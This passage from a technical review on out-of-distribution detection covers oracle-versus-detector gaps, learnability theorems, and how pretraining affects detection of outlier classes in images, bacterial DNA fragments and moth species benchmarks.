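When the outliers came from a new dataset, the classifier lost most of its advantage on ImageNet-1k and did worse than VarRatio on CIFAR-100. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network hardly changed the results (99.08% on ImageNet-1k with the same outlier dataset), so a more flexible oracle doesn't always detect outliers much better.

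The ImageNet figure is suspiciously high for another reason. It averages five outlier datasets, so even if the classifier was perfect on the other four, it must have reached at least 94.5% on SSB-hard. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images they checked. A detector that rejected every image without ID objects and ranked the rest no better than chance would reach only about 79%. The linear classifier was probably using other differences between the datasets, such as how the photos were taken or what else they showed.

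ImageNet-OOD should be less vulnerable to this because its images come from the same collection as the ID images. Still, a practical detector can't necessarily close the whole gap with the oracle, because that would require information about the outliers that a deployed system may not have.

### Other measurements of the gap

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured the same kind of gap independently of Li and colleagues, in images, text and scanned documents. The work began with an audit of a detector that scored below chance on a document benchmark because the network had trained on the supposed outlier class. Across 19 settings without this fault, a linear classifier trained with examples of the outliers had an AUROC of 87% to 100%. Detectors without such examples usually scored 2 to 10 points lower on near outliers. The largest gap was 29 points, with newsgroup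 posts about Mac hardware as the outliers.

One image result helps explain why ResNets did so badly in the 2021 experiments. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the trained classifier reached 95.3% using a fine-tuned ResNet-50's features, but the better of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance reached only 63.5%. The features contained most of the information needed to separate the outliers, but neither distance could use it. BiT may have had the same problem, although its ResNets were pretrained differently.

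Balachandran also explains mathematically why the gap persists. Suppose the ID and outlier features have the same covariance Σ and their means differ by Δ. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance then depends only on the length

‖Σ^(−1/2) Δ‖

and not on the direction of Δ. In the 100-feature example, it makes no difference to Mahalanobis distance which feature the outliers change. The oracle does better because it learns which feature to look at.

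An earlier version of the paper claimed that the gap grows as outliers become more similar to the in-distribution classes. Balachandran withdrew the claim after finding that the measure of similarity was itself a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation shrank from −0.79 to −0.035. It is therefore unclear whether near outliers are harder to detect mainly because detectors use the features badly or because the features contain less of the information needed to detect them.

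The size of the gap also depends on which detectors the comparison includes. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, compares a trained classifier with the average of 15 detectors. It treats the detection method as the main limitation if the classifier reaches at least 55% and beats that average by at least 5 points. Two tasks met these criteria, but neither did under a stricter comparison. To check that the classifier's success wasn't due to overfitting, the researchers also retrained it 100 times with shuffled ID and outlier labels. This control would be useful in any oracle test.

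Fine-tuning can cause even a pretrained network to lose useful features. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) argues that when all the ID images come from one narrow field, training tends to discard features that identify the field, because they don't help predict the labels. One ResNet initialized with pretrained weights accepted 38.9% of outliers from other fields at the usual 95% threshold. Frozen models such as CLIP keep these features but may lack the finer ones needed to separate classes within the field. CIFAR-100 covers a wide range of objects, which may be why Fort and colleagues found fine-tuning so helpful.

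### What the learnability theorems prove

Li and colleagues tested particular networks, whereas Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any algorithm can learn to detect outliers from in-distribution data alone. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), covers both error rates and AUROC.

For AUROC, let D be a pair of distributions, one for ID inputs and one for outliers. The algorithm A receives a sample S of n labelled ID inputs and produces a score A(S). OOD detection is learnable over a set of such pairs if some algorithm satisfies

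E[ supᵣ AUROC(r; D) − AUROC(A(S); D) ] ≤ ε(n)

for every D in the set, where ε(n) falls to zero as n grows. The first term is the best AUROC that any available score r could achieve, so the algorithm is allowed to make errors that no score could avoid. But with enough ID data it has to come close to the best score, whatever the outliers turn out to be.

Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the set includes every pair of distributions, unless the available scores are so limited that the choice between them is trivial. To see why, suppose half of the ID images are wolves and half are foxes. In one case, the outliers are dogs that look exactly like the wolves, and in the other, they are jackals that look exactly like the foxes.

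| Familiarity score | AUROC, outliers look like wolves | AUROC, outliers look like foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foxes above wolves | 75% | 25% |
| Wolves above foxes | 25% | 75% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |

The best possible AUROC is 75% in both cases, but reaching it requires opposite scores. The ID images are the same, so the algorithm can't distinguish the cases, even with more photos of wolves and foxes. Whatever scores it assigns, its AUROC will be at least 25 points below the best in one of the cases.

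Impossibility can persist even when no outlier looks exactly like an ID input. The theorem for AUROC uses the VC dimension d, a measure of how flexible the available scores are. If d is finite, any input could be ranked lowest by some score, and there are at least

(28d + 14) log(14d + 7)

possible inputs, then no algorithm can learn detection for every pair of non-overlapping distributions. This condition is easy to meet with images. Even if d were a trillion, fewer than 10¹⁵ possible inputs would be enough, while there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

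These results rule out a guarantee against every conceivable outlier, but most applications need much less than that. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable for some restricted sets of distributions. For example, if the number of possible ID distributions is finite, detection is learnable in terms of error rate exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. The condition is that, for each ID distribution, a single detector is nearly as good as possible on the ID inputs and on every outlier distribution that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues argue that detection is learnable for images when the outliers clearly differ from the ID images in both content and style, which describes far outliers better than near ones.

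*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) argues that the existing theory is too pessimistic. It distinguishes uniform learnability, where one bound on the amount of data must work for every problem, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount needed can vary from problem to problem. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. This requirement is closer to practice, where a developer needs a detector for one application, but meeting it still requires conditions on the distributions involved.

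### What pretraining assumes about outliers

The impossibility theorems apply to every algorithm that turns ID data into a detector, including one that uses pretrained weights. In the wolf and fox example, even with the best pretrained features, we would not know which outliers to expect.

Pretraining helps because real outliers often differ from ID images in ways that are common in photos. A network trained on millions of photos learns features for common differences, such as those between kinds of animal, and gives less weight to differences such as small changes in lighting. Using these features for detection means assuming that outliers will differ in these common ways. The assumption is good for dogs and trucks, which explains how detection can improve without any examples of the outliers. A larger pretraining dataset can make the assumption more accurate for some outliers without making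 it true for all of them.

The right assumption also depends on what the developer wants to flag. Li and colleagues imagine a set of ID images, half of dogs and half of cats, that covers a thousand dog breeds and ten cat breeds. Each dog breed is then a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that accurately learned how common each breed is would rate dogs as far less familiar than cats. That would not help a developer who wants to detect other animals.

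Suppose a developer supplies only photos of golden retrievers. A tolling retriever is an outlier if the class is "golden retriever" but in-distribution if the class is "dog". The photos and the pretrained features are the same in both cases, so a detector that uses nothing else must give the same answer. CLIP can use the class name to tell the two cases apart, but only if it learned during pretraining what the name covers.

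## Outlier classes that the model met during pretraining

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested whether a network flags outliers, such as dogs, more easily if it learned about them during pretraining. They found that this depends a lot on the pretraining method.

### Held-out ImageNet photos as outliers

Miyai and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, froze them, and trained only a final linear layer on images of the in-distribution (ID) classes. Developers often adapt large models this way because it takes little compute. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photos of common objects) and Food-101 (photos of dishes). The main outliers came from ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet-1k classes, after removing those that overlapped with the ID classes. The pretraining data did not include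 these outlier photos, but it did include other photos of the same classes, such as toasters and strawberries.

The networks were a ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer with about as many parameters. Some copies had learned from ImageNet-1k's labels. Others had learned from the same images without labels, using methods that compare altered copies of each image (BYOL, SwAV and MoCo v2 for the ResNet, iBOT and DINO for the transformer). All the copies had therefore met the outlier classes. The last three columns give AUROC with MSP:

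| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 against ImageNet-30 | CIFAR-10 against ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 75.73% | 75.68% | 89.54% | 98.16% |
| ViT-S | iBOT | 78.45% | 74.42% | 55.51% | 80.68% |
| ViT-S | DINO | 76.49% | 73.29% | 56.62% | 80.00% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 73.77% | 73.88% | 79.98% | 95.77% |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 76.54% | 72.87% | 72.50% | 86.02% |
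| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 76.33% | 73.28% | 71.67% | 81.05% |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | 71.91% | 69.22% | 49.23% | 69.39% |

iBOT and DINO gave slightly better CIFAR-100 classifiers than supervised pretraining did, and they detected CIFAR-10 images almost as well. On the ImageNet photos, however, they were more than 30 points behind and not far above chance. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the self-supervised ResNets were about as confident on ID images as the supervised one. They went wrong by being confident on the outliers too.

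Most of these outliers are not near the ID classes. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, 13 outlier classes remained, including toasters, strawberries and manhole covers. American alligators are near, because CIFAR-100 includes crocodiles. Digital clocks arguably belong in CIFAR-100's clock class, but one doubtful class out of 13 can't explain a gap of over 30 points.

The low resolution of CIFAR images can't explain the whole gap either. When Food-101 was the ID dataset, the ID and outlier images were all ordinary photographs, and the supervised ResNet-50 still reached 93.57% on ImageNet-30, compared with 68.66% for MoCo v2.

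### Clusters and scattered features

Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two kinds of pretraining arrange the outliers. Training on labels pushes all toasters towards the same point in feature space, so they form a cluster away from the ID classes. Self-supervised training doesn't pull toasters together in this way, so they end up scattered, and some fall in regions that the new linear layer assigns to an ID class.

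Suppose a frozen network has two features, and the ID classes are wolf, at (3, 0), and bus, at (−3, 0). The linear layer uses the first feature as the logit for wolf and its negative as the logit for bus. If the toasters lie near (0, 6), both logits are about 0 and MSP is about 50%, so the detector can flag them. If the toasters are scattered along the line from (−3, 6) to (3, 6), their average position is the same, but a toaster at (3, 6) gets logits of 3 and −3 and an MSP of 99.8%, the same as a typical wolf's.

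This account is plausible, but Miyai and colleagues illustrate it with a drawing instead of measured features, and some results don't fit it well. A cluster helps only if it lies away from the ID classes. If outliers closely resemble an ID class, their cluster may lie on the ID side of the boundary, and the detector will then accept nearly all of them. Something like this may have happened with the fur seals in NINCO.

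With Max-Logit, MoCo v2 had an AUROC of 35.80% on CIFAR-100 against ImageNet-30. This is well below chance, so the outliers tended to get higher logits than the ID images. Scattering could make outliers look like ID images, but it can't easily explain this result. One possible reason is that sharp photographs produce longer feature vectors than enlarged CIFAR images, which would raise the logits.

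Full fine-tuning removed most of the gap. On CIFAR-10 against ImageNet-30, MoCo v2 rose from 69.39% to 93.04%, while the supervised ResNet-50 rose only from 95.77% to 97.09%. Miyai and colleagues suggest that the networks became more alike because fine-tuning erased what they had learned about the outliers. But if that information had helped the supervised network, losing it should have lowered its score. The improvement fits better with Fort and colleagues' observation that fine-tuning drew each ID class into a tighter cluster in their models' features.

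*Large Class Separation is not what you need* (2023) reports that the most advanced strategies for raising accuracy on the pretraining task separate its classes more strongly, and that this separation is associated with less transferable knowledge. A network with tighter pretraining clusters could therefore be better at flagging classes from its pretraining data but worse at representing ID classes absent from that data.

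### A linear classifier on CLIP

Miyai and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image features, without using any class names, and did the same with OpenCLIP, a version trained on the two-billion-pair LAION-2B dataset. These are the AUROCs for ViT-B/16 with MSP and CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset:

| Outliers | Supervised | CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-30 | 93.42% | 68.04% | 73.54% |
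| iNaturalist plants | 84.78% | 71.66% | 80.06% |
| Places | 81.75% | 61.41% | 73.34% |
| SUN | 81.91% | 61.09% | 73.05% |

Miyai and colleagues assume that CLIP's 400 million web training images cover most natural photographs, so they treat all four outlier sets as familiar to CLIP. They conclude that CLIP's features scatter the outliers, as the other self-supervised features do.

The results only partly support this explanation. The supervised network did 9 to 12 points better on ImageNet-30, whose classes it had been trained on with labels, than on the other sets, and CLIP had no comparable advantage. But CLIP was also 13 to 21 points behind the supervised network on the other three sets, so labelled exposure to the outliers can't account for the whole difference. OpenCLIP had about five times as much training data as CLIP and did better on every set. Training on more kinds of image without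 class labels evidently doesn't harm detection in itself, though the two models' training collections also differed.

### Comparing images directly

As a remedy, Miyai and colleagues propose ignoring the linear layer. Their detector rescales the frozen features to length 1 and then measures nearest-neighbour distance. In the toy example, this would flag the toaster at (3, 6), since no wolf has a second feature near 6.

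| ID classes against outliers | Network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against ImageNet-30 | ViT-S, DINO | 56.62% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-100 against ImageNet-30 | ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 49.23% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-100 against ImageNet-30 | ViT-B/16, CLIP | 68.04% | 99.97% |
| Food-101 against ImageNet-30 | ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 68.66% | 99.77% |
| Caltech-101 against ImageNet-20 | ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 85.36% | 96.36% |
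| Caltech-101 against ImageNet-20 | ResNet-50, CLIP | 86.37% | 90.36% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, labels | 88.31% | 81.55% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 84.84% | 76.97% |

(ImageNet-20 here is a different selection of classes from the one in the CLIP experiments.)

A detector could have earned the perfect scores in the first rows by blur alone, because the CIFAR images had been enlarged from 32 pixels wide while the ImageNet photos were sharp. Lee and Kang similarly found that detectors fitted to outlier data largely learned to recognise a dataset. Shrinking the ImageNet photos to 32 pixels before enlarging them, as Barkley and colleagues did with their test images, would remove the difference in blur.

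The remedy also raised MoCo v2 from 68.66% to 99.77% on Food-101, so resolution isn't the only reason it works. But food is easy to tell from toasters and alligators, and the gains were smaller with Caltech-101, which covers a wide range of objects. On the one near-OOD test, nearest-neighbour distance scored 3 to 8 points lower than MSP with all four kinds of ResNet pretraining.

ViM, which uses both the features and the logits, did well on both kinds of outlier. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it reached about 90% against CIFAR-100 and 100% against ImageNet-30 with every kind of pretraining. The four networks were within about a point of each other on CIFAR-100, the near test, so the kind of pretraining hardly mattered with ViM.

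### Overlap of class and overlap of style

An outlier can resemble the pretraining data in two ways. Its class may be there, or its style may be, meaning the resolution, framing and general look of the image. The outlier sets in these experiments combine the two differently for a network pretrained on ImageNet-1k:

| Outliers | Class in the pretraining data | Style like the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
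| ImageNet-30 | Yes | Yes |
| iNaturalist plants and SUN scenes | Mostly no | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | Mostly yes | No |

Comparing the first two rows shows what class overlap adds when the style is similar. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the ResNet-50s had these AUROCs with MSP:

| Pretraining | ImageNet-30 | iNaturalist plants | SUN scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 95.77% | 87.31% | 89.85% |
| BYOL | 86.02% | 83.63% | 88.40% |
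| SwAV | 81.05% | 87.45% | 88.69% |
| MoCo v2 | 69.39% | 73.79% | 78.69% |

The supervised network detected classes from its pretraining data 6 to 8 points better than plants and scenes. SwAV detected the pretraining classes 6 to 8 points worse, and MoCo v2 4 to 9 points worse. The networks were tested on the same images, so the outliers' difficulty alone can't explain why the order reversed. Pretraining on a class seems to help MSP detect it if the network learned it as a class, but can hurt if the network learned only to tell individual images apart.

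CIFAR-10 is harder to label as familiar or unfamiliar to the pretrained networks. Miyai and colleagues treat it as unfamiliar because its images are so small, and they say that earlier studies such as Fort and colleagues' did not fully investigate the effect of pretraining for this reason. But its classes are certainly in ImageNet-21k. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes CIFARNet, a counterpart of CIFAR-10 with 20,000 ImageNet-21k images in each of the ten classes. *CINIC-10 is not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (2018) describes a similar dataset with 21,000 images per class from an earlier ImageNet release. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so ImageNet-21k has at least four times as many images of each class.

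Even the 1,000-class ImageNet covers most of the ten classes. *RNNPool* (2020) matches nine of them to ImageNet classes, although it matches "horse" to "horse cart". The tenth, deer, has no match, so *RNNPool* takes its deer images from the full ImageNet collection.

A network may or may not be able to use what it learned from sharp photos on tiny ones. CLIP largely can, since it recognised most CIFAR-10 images as outliers once it had their class names. In the linear-layer experiments, however, labelled and unlabelled pretraining differed by less than 5 points on this test. If class overlap were enough, the supervised networks should have had a large advantage here too.

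Full fine-tuning may make the transfer easier, because it trains every layer on 50,000 small images. Fort and colleagues' transformer could have learned what dogs look like from ImageNet-21k and then adjusted to the low resolution on CIFAR-100. The small size of the images is therefore not a good reason to treat CIFAR-10 as new to the model.

### The same exposure under two scores

NINCO gives another way to examine class overlap, because only nine of its 64 outlier classes belong to an ImageNet-21k class. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference overall in how much pretraining helped with the two groups, but their results for individual scores reveal a pattern. The table shows how many points ImageNet-21k pretraining took off the average FPR95, so higher is better:

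| Network | MSP, 55 classes without overlap | MSP, 9 classes with overlap | Mahalanobis, without overlap | Mahalanobis, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 13.5 | 18.3 | 24.9 | 33.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 6.1 | 20.9 | 18.8 | −1.8 |
| DeiT3-B, 384 pixels | −2.5 | 6.8 | 16.3 | 9.1 |
| DeiT3-B, 224 pixels | 1.3 | 6.2 | 14.6 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 12.7 | 18.3 | 28.3 | 14.2 |
| BiT | 4.5 | 12.1 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
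| EfficientNetV2-M | 14.1 | 14.6 | 3.5 | −1.1 |

With MSP, pretraining helped more on the overlapping classes for every network, although the difference was negligible for EfficientNetV2. This agrees with the results of Miyai and colleagues, and with the sharp rise in AUROC that Li and colleagues saw on ImageNet-OOD after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. With Mahalanobis distance, pretraining helped less on the overlapping classes for every network except ViT, so even labelled exposure doesn't always have the same effect.

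Nine classes is a small sample, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that these classes also differ in difficulty from the other 55. Still, pretraining clearly improved detection of those 55 in most cases, often by more than 10 points. Much of the benefit of pretraining therefore probably comes from generally useful features, although some of the 55 classes may appear in ImageNet-21k under broader labels.

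### Removing the classes from pretraining

No published experiment appears to have pretrained the same network with and without photographs of the outlier classes and compared how well each version detected those classes.

*OpenPatch* (2023) deals with 3D point clouds, which are sets of points on the surface of an object. The detectors use a frozen network pretrained on a large collection of 3D models. The in-distribution examples are synthetic objects, and the test inputs are scans of real objects. In one experiment, the researchers repeated the pretraining without any class that matched or resembled an in-distribution or outlier class.

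When the ID and outlier classes were removed from the pretraining set, two of the four detection scores got worse and two got better. The paper's own method, which compares small patches of each object with patches of the ID objects, fell from an average AUROC of 72.0% to 67.1%. Nearest-neighbour distance rose from 57.3% to 62.1%. The researchers attribute the loss mostly to the smaller pretraining set, which is possible, but to check this they would have needed to remove an equal number of unrelated examples instead. Because both sets of classes were removed together, the experiment also can't separate the effect of having seen the outlier classes from the effect of having seen the ID classes.

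Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a photograph classifier without classes related to CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10 supplied the ID classes, not the outliers. They were measuring benefits other than outlier detection, including resistance to wrong training labels. Averaged over different amounts of label noise, the classifier's error was 28.7% without pretraining, 15.9% with ordinary pretraining and 14.5% with pretraining that left out the related classes. Pretraining can thus improve a classifier a great deal without examples of the classes it will be trained to recognize, but outlier detection may depend more on whether the pretraining data included the outlier classes.

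A removal experiment on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 would need care in choosing which classes to remove. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) lists the ImageNet-1k classes that resemble CIFAR-10 classes, including white wolves and red wolves, but wolf is an ID class in this test. Removing every class on the list would remove wolves as well as dogs, so a drop in AUROC could come from worse features for either.

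Researchers could measure the effect of exposure to the outlier classes more clearly with three pretraining runs: one with all the classes, one without the outlier classes, and one without an equal number of images from unrelated classes. Because the last two datasets would be the same size, a difference between their results would show the effect of exposure. Researchers would also have to check the backgrounds of the remaining photos for objects from the outlier classes, such as dogs. This is manageable for ImageNet but much harder for web collections like the one used to train DINOv3.

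### A parallel from distorted images

The same uncertainty affects research on covariate shift. ImageNet-C, a standard test, adds noise, blur and other distortions to ImageNet photos that a good classifier should still label correctly. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that web datasets contain many blurred and compressed pictures. A high score may therefore mean that a model generalises well, or only that its training data included similar distortions.

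The replacement for ImageNet-C uses six artificial distortions that should be rare online. For example, one rebuilds the photo as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, the new images are about 70 from LAION's web images, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C's. Most of the 58 vision models tested were much less accurate on the new images than on ImageNet-C's, and accuracy varied more between models.

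Lower accuracy doesn't prove that exposure had inflated the older scores, because the researchers designed the strongest distortions to be so severe that either people or a vision transformer could only guess. Even so, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers, so large models can handle some distortions that were probably absent from their training data. Outlier classes are harder to test this way, because finding a natural class that is missing from billions of web images is harder than inventing a new distortion.

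## Classes that web pretraining hardly covers, in bacterial genomes and specialist images

Two specialist fields make it easier to find outlier classes that were absent from pretraining. Public databases record when each bacterial genome appeared, so researchers can choose outliers newer than all the training data. Species have standard scientific names, which researchers can compare with a pretraining dataset's labels.

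### Bacteria sorted by date

A medical test for bacteria in blood can work by reading short pieces of DNA. By one estimate, 60% to 80% of bacterial sequences come from bacteria that are still unknown. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a benchmark for this problem from 11,672 public genomes. Its classes are genera (groups of related species, such as *Salmonella*), which they dated by the earliest genome in the database:

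| Role | Number of genera | Earliest genome |
|---|---|---|
| ID classes | 10 | Before 2011 |
| Validation outliers | 60 | 2011 to 2015 |
| Test outliers | 60 | 2016 or later |

The dates are when the genomes were released, so microbiologists may have known some of the genera long before. Because the ID test sequences also come from genomes released in 2016 or later, a detector can't succeed just by recognising recent data. Every input is a fragment of 250 base pairs, written in the letters A, C, G and T.

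### Pretraining on masked letters

Fort and colleagues used this benchmark to test whether pretraining also helps outside images. They trained a six-layer transformer in two stages.

1. They hid 15% of the letters in each unlabelled sequence and trained the network to predict them from the rest. It got 48% right, compared with about 25% for guessing.
2. They averaged the network's vectors over all positions, added a linear classifier, and fine-tuned everything on labelled sequences from the ten ID genera.

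The network learned from the benchmark's own training set, about a million sequences, and its unlabelled validation data, not from a large general dataset like ImageNet-21k. The validation data include the 60 validation outlier genera, so its training covered many bacteria outside its label list, but none of the 60 test genera.

| Model | Accuracy on ID genera | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
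| Convolutional network, no pretraining | 85.93% | 64.75% | 65.84% |
| Pretrained transformer | 89.84% | 77.49% | 73.53% |

With Mahalanobis distance, the share of wrongly ranked pairs fell from 35% to 23%. That is a reduction of about a third, compared with about three-quarters for the 2021 improvement on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The new detector would also be hard to use, because to catch 95% of the outliers it has to flag 68% of the in-distribution sequences.

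Few-shot outlier exposure helped less than with images. The AUROC was 82.21% with one sequence from each of the 60 test genera and 88.49% with 100 from each.

### A method without pretraining that came close

Fort and colleagues' pretrained transformer was only 2 points better than the best earlier detector. In their 2019 paper, Ren and colleagues reached 75.5% without pretraining, using a method other than MSP. Fort and colleagues give the previous best as 66%, but that is the figure for MSP with a convolutional network.

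The method starts with a generative network trained to predict each letter of an ID sequence from the letters before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence. This is a poor familiarity score on its own (AUROC 62.6%) because it depends heavily on the share of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. An unfamiliar genus can therefore score high if its composition is easy to predict.

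To correct for this, Ren and colleagues trained a second "background" network on copies of the ID sequences with some letters randomly replaced. The replacements damage patterns specific to the ID genera but leave the network able to learn general composition. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

LLR(x) = log [p(x) / p_background(x)]

Suppose the main network gives each letter of an ID sequence a typical probability of 0.30, and the background network gives it 0.27. Over 250 letters, the score is 250 × log(0.30/0.27), or about 26. An outlier with an easily predicted composition might get 0.33 from the main network and 0.32 from the background network. The main network gives this outlier a higher probability than the ID sequence, but the outlier's score is only about 8, so the detector can flag it.

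The likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned and a pretrained language model works on the same principle. Fort and colleagues tested the pretrained DNA transformer only with MSP and Mahalanobis distance. Testing it with the ratio too might have shown whether combining the two improvements helps more than either alone.

### Genetic distance and detection

With 60 test genera, researchers can check whether close relatives of the ID classes are harder to detect. Both teams measured the genetic distance between each outlier and its nearest ID genus by comparing how often short strings of DNA letters occur in their genomes.

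For the convolutional network with Mahalanobis distance, Fort and colleagues found no relationship between how distant a genus was and its AUROC (r² = 0.0000). With MSP, how distant a genus was explained about 12% of the variation in AUROC between genera. They report a clearer relationship for the pretrained transformer, with distant genera easier to detect. Ren and colleagues saw a similar contrast, with a correlation of 0.57 for their likelihood ratio and 0.28 for a weaker detector, an ensemble of 20 classifiers.

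A poor detector can evidently miss distant relatives as well as close ones, so the usual pattern, in which closer relatives are harder to detect, appears only when the detector works reasonably well. Even a correlation of 0.57 explains only about a third of the variation. The rest could come from some genera having more distinctive DNA than others in fragments of this length, or from relatives among the validation genera that were in the transformer's pretraining data.

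### Why AUROC stayed below 80%

The small amount of pretraining data is one plausible reason. The transformer learned from ten ID genera and the validation data, which cover far fewer classes than ImageNet-21k. With more genomes from before 2016, it might have learned more about how bacteria differ.

The fragments may also contain too little information. A bacterial genome usually has millions of letters, and many 250-letter stretches may look similar across genera. The transformer misclassified about 10% of ID sequences with only ten classes, about the same error rate as ViT-B/16 on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Short fragments would also explain why outlier examples helped less, because even 100 fragments cover only 25,000 letters of a genus's DNA, while one photograph usually shows a whole dog.

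Many of the classes are closely related. The ID and outlier genera are mixed together in the bacterial family tree, and the outliers *Leclercia* and *Lelliottia* belong to the same family as the ID genera *Escherichia* and *Salmonella*.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because it has only one pretraining set and one sequence length. Like the CIFAR experiment, it lacks a test of the same transformer without pretraining. The pretrained transformer does detect classes that were absent from pretraining better than the best earlier method, which is some evidence that its features are generally useful. But the improvement is small, and part of it could come from the new architecture.

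### Moths that ImageNet does not contain

*Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025), a more recent benchmark, comes closer to isolating the effect of pretraining. It tests whether classifiers of moth species can flag species outside their list. For Central America, the ID set has 636 species and about 72,000 training images. The near outliers are 1,724 other species from in or around the region, 45% of which share a genus with an ID species. A second set has 4,662 species from Australia, only 3% of which share a genus with an ID species.

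Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the Central American moths from scratch and again after pretraining on ImageNet-1k, which they say contains no moths. It does contain several butterflies, so the pretrained network had met some relatives. These are the AUROCs on the local outliers:

| Score | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.7% | 86.0% |
| Max-Logit | 86.5% | 87.6% |
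| Mahalanobis distance | 82.1% | 87.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.9% | 86.3% |
| ViM | 83.3% | 88.1% |

In Chen and colleagues' results, the scores that use the features clearly improved with pretraining, by 4 to 5 points. MSP did not improve, even though the classifier's accuracy rose from about 85% to 89%, and a few other scores fell much further than MSP did. These results don't support the paper's claim that every pretrained model outperformed its counterpart trained from scratch. On NINCO, too, pretraining usually helped Mahalanobis distance more than MSP with classes it had not covered.

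Pretraining on general photographs can therefore improve detection of species that none of those photographs show, but the benefit is modest. With the best of these simple scores in each case, AUROC rises from about 87% to 89%. ResNets gained less than vision transformers on CIFAR, and ImageNet-1k is much smaller than ImageNet-21k, so a different network and dataset might have helped more.

Training on related species made a larger difference. Chen and colleagues trained some networks to treat images of 4,000 additional moth species, none of which appeared in the tests, as outliers. The best such network, also pretrained on ImageNet-1k, reached 92.05% on local outliers. In another comparison, replacing these moths with ordinary images from Tiny ImageNet lowered AUROC from 90.07% to 85.25%. Training on example outliers can therefore help a network detect outlier classes it wasn't trained on,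 provided that the examples come from the same field.

The detectors seem to rely on the moths. On a subset of images, MSP had an AUROC of 80.01%. Covering the background lowered this only to 76.01%, but covering the moth lowered it to 46.57%, slightly worse than chance.

### Pretraining on biology or on general photographs

BioCLIP is a version of CLIP trained to recognise species from a large collection of images of living things. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned its image encoder and a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-1k, apparently on the same Central American moths. They left out every outlier species that appeared in BioCLIP's pretraining data.

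| Pretraining of ViT-B/16 | Accuracy | Local outliers, MSP | Local outliers, Max-Logit | Australian outliers, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 83.59% | 85.02% | 85.59% | 85.39% |
| BioCLIP | 91.14% | 90.22% | 90.70% | 91.61% |

With MSP, BioCLIP pretraining removed about a third of the wrongly ranked pairs on local outliers. Exposure to the outlier species can't explain this improvement. Exposure to the ID species is unlikely to explain much of it, because only 71 of the 636 ID species were in BioCLIP's training data. BioCLIP had probably learned which kinds of detail distinguish species in general.

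It is less clear that the biological content of BioCLIP's training data was responsible, since BioCLIP was also trained on text and on more images than ImageNet-1k contains. The general model was also a weak baseline. It did no better than the ResNet-50 with the same pretraining, and Chen and colleagues did not include a stronger general model such as DINOv2.

BioCLIP without fine-tuning did much worse. With Max-Logit, its AUROC on local outliers was 76% to 80% across the benchmark's three regions. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on labelled images of the ID moths reached 84% to 88% on the same species with MSP. Chen and colleagues suggest that BioCLIP did worse because moths and butterflies make up less than 2% of the species in its training data.

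*BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a successor to BioCLIP trained on TreeOfLife-200M, a much larger collection with more species and more types of image. The new model classifies rare species much better than the original. Running the moth test on both models would show whether scale also improves detection within a field, but the training data would need to be checked again for the outlier species, because a larger collection is likely to include more of them.

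### Species that may be new to science

Most of the moth outliers are known species that the researchers withheld. *TerraIncognita* (2025), another benchmark for discovering insect species, criticizes existing datasets for relying heavily on such simulated novelty. Chen and colleagues partly address this with 197 images of 133 outlier species from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. Nearly 60 of these species are probably undescribed, judging by how much their DNA differs from the closest match in a reference database.

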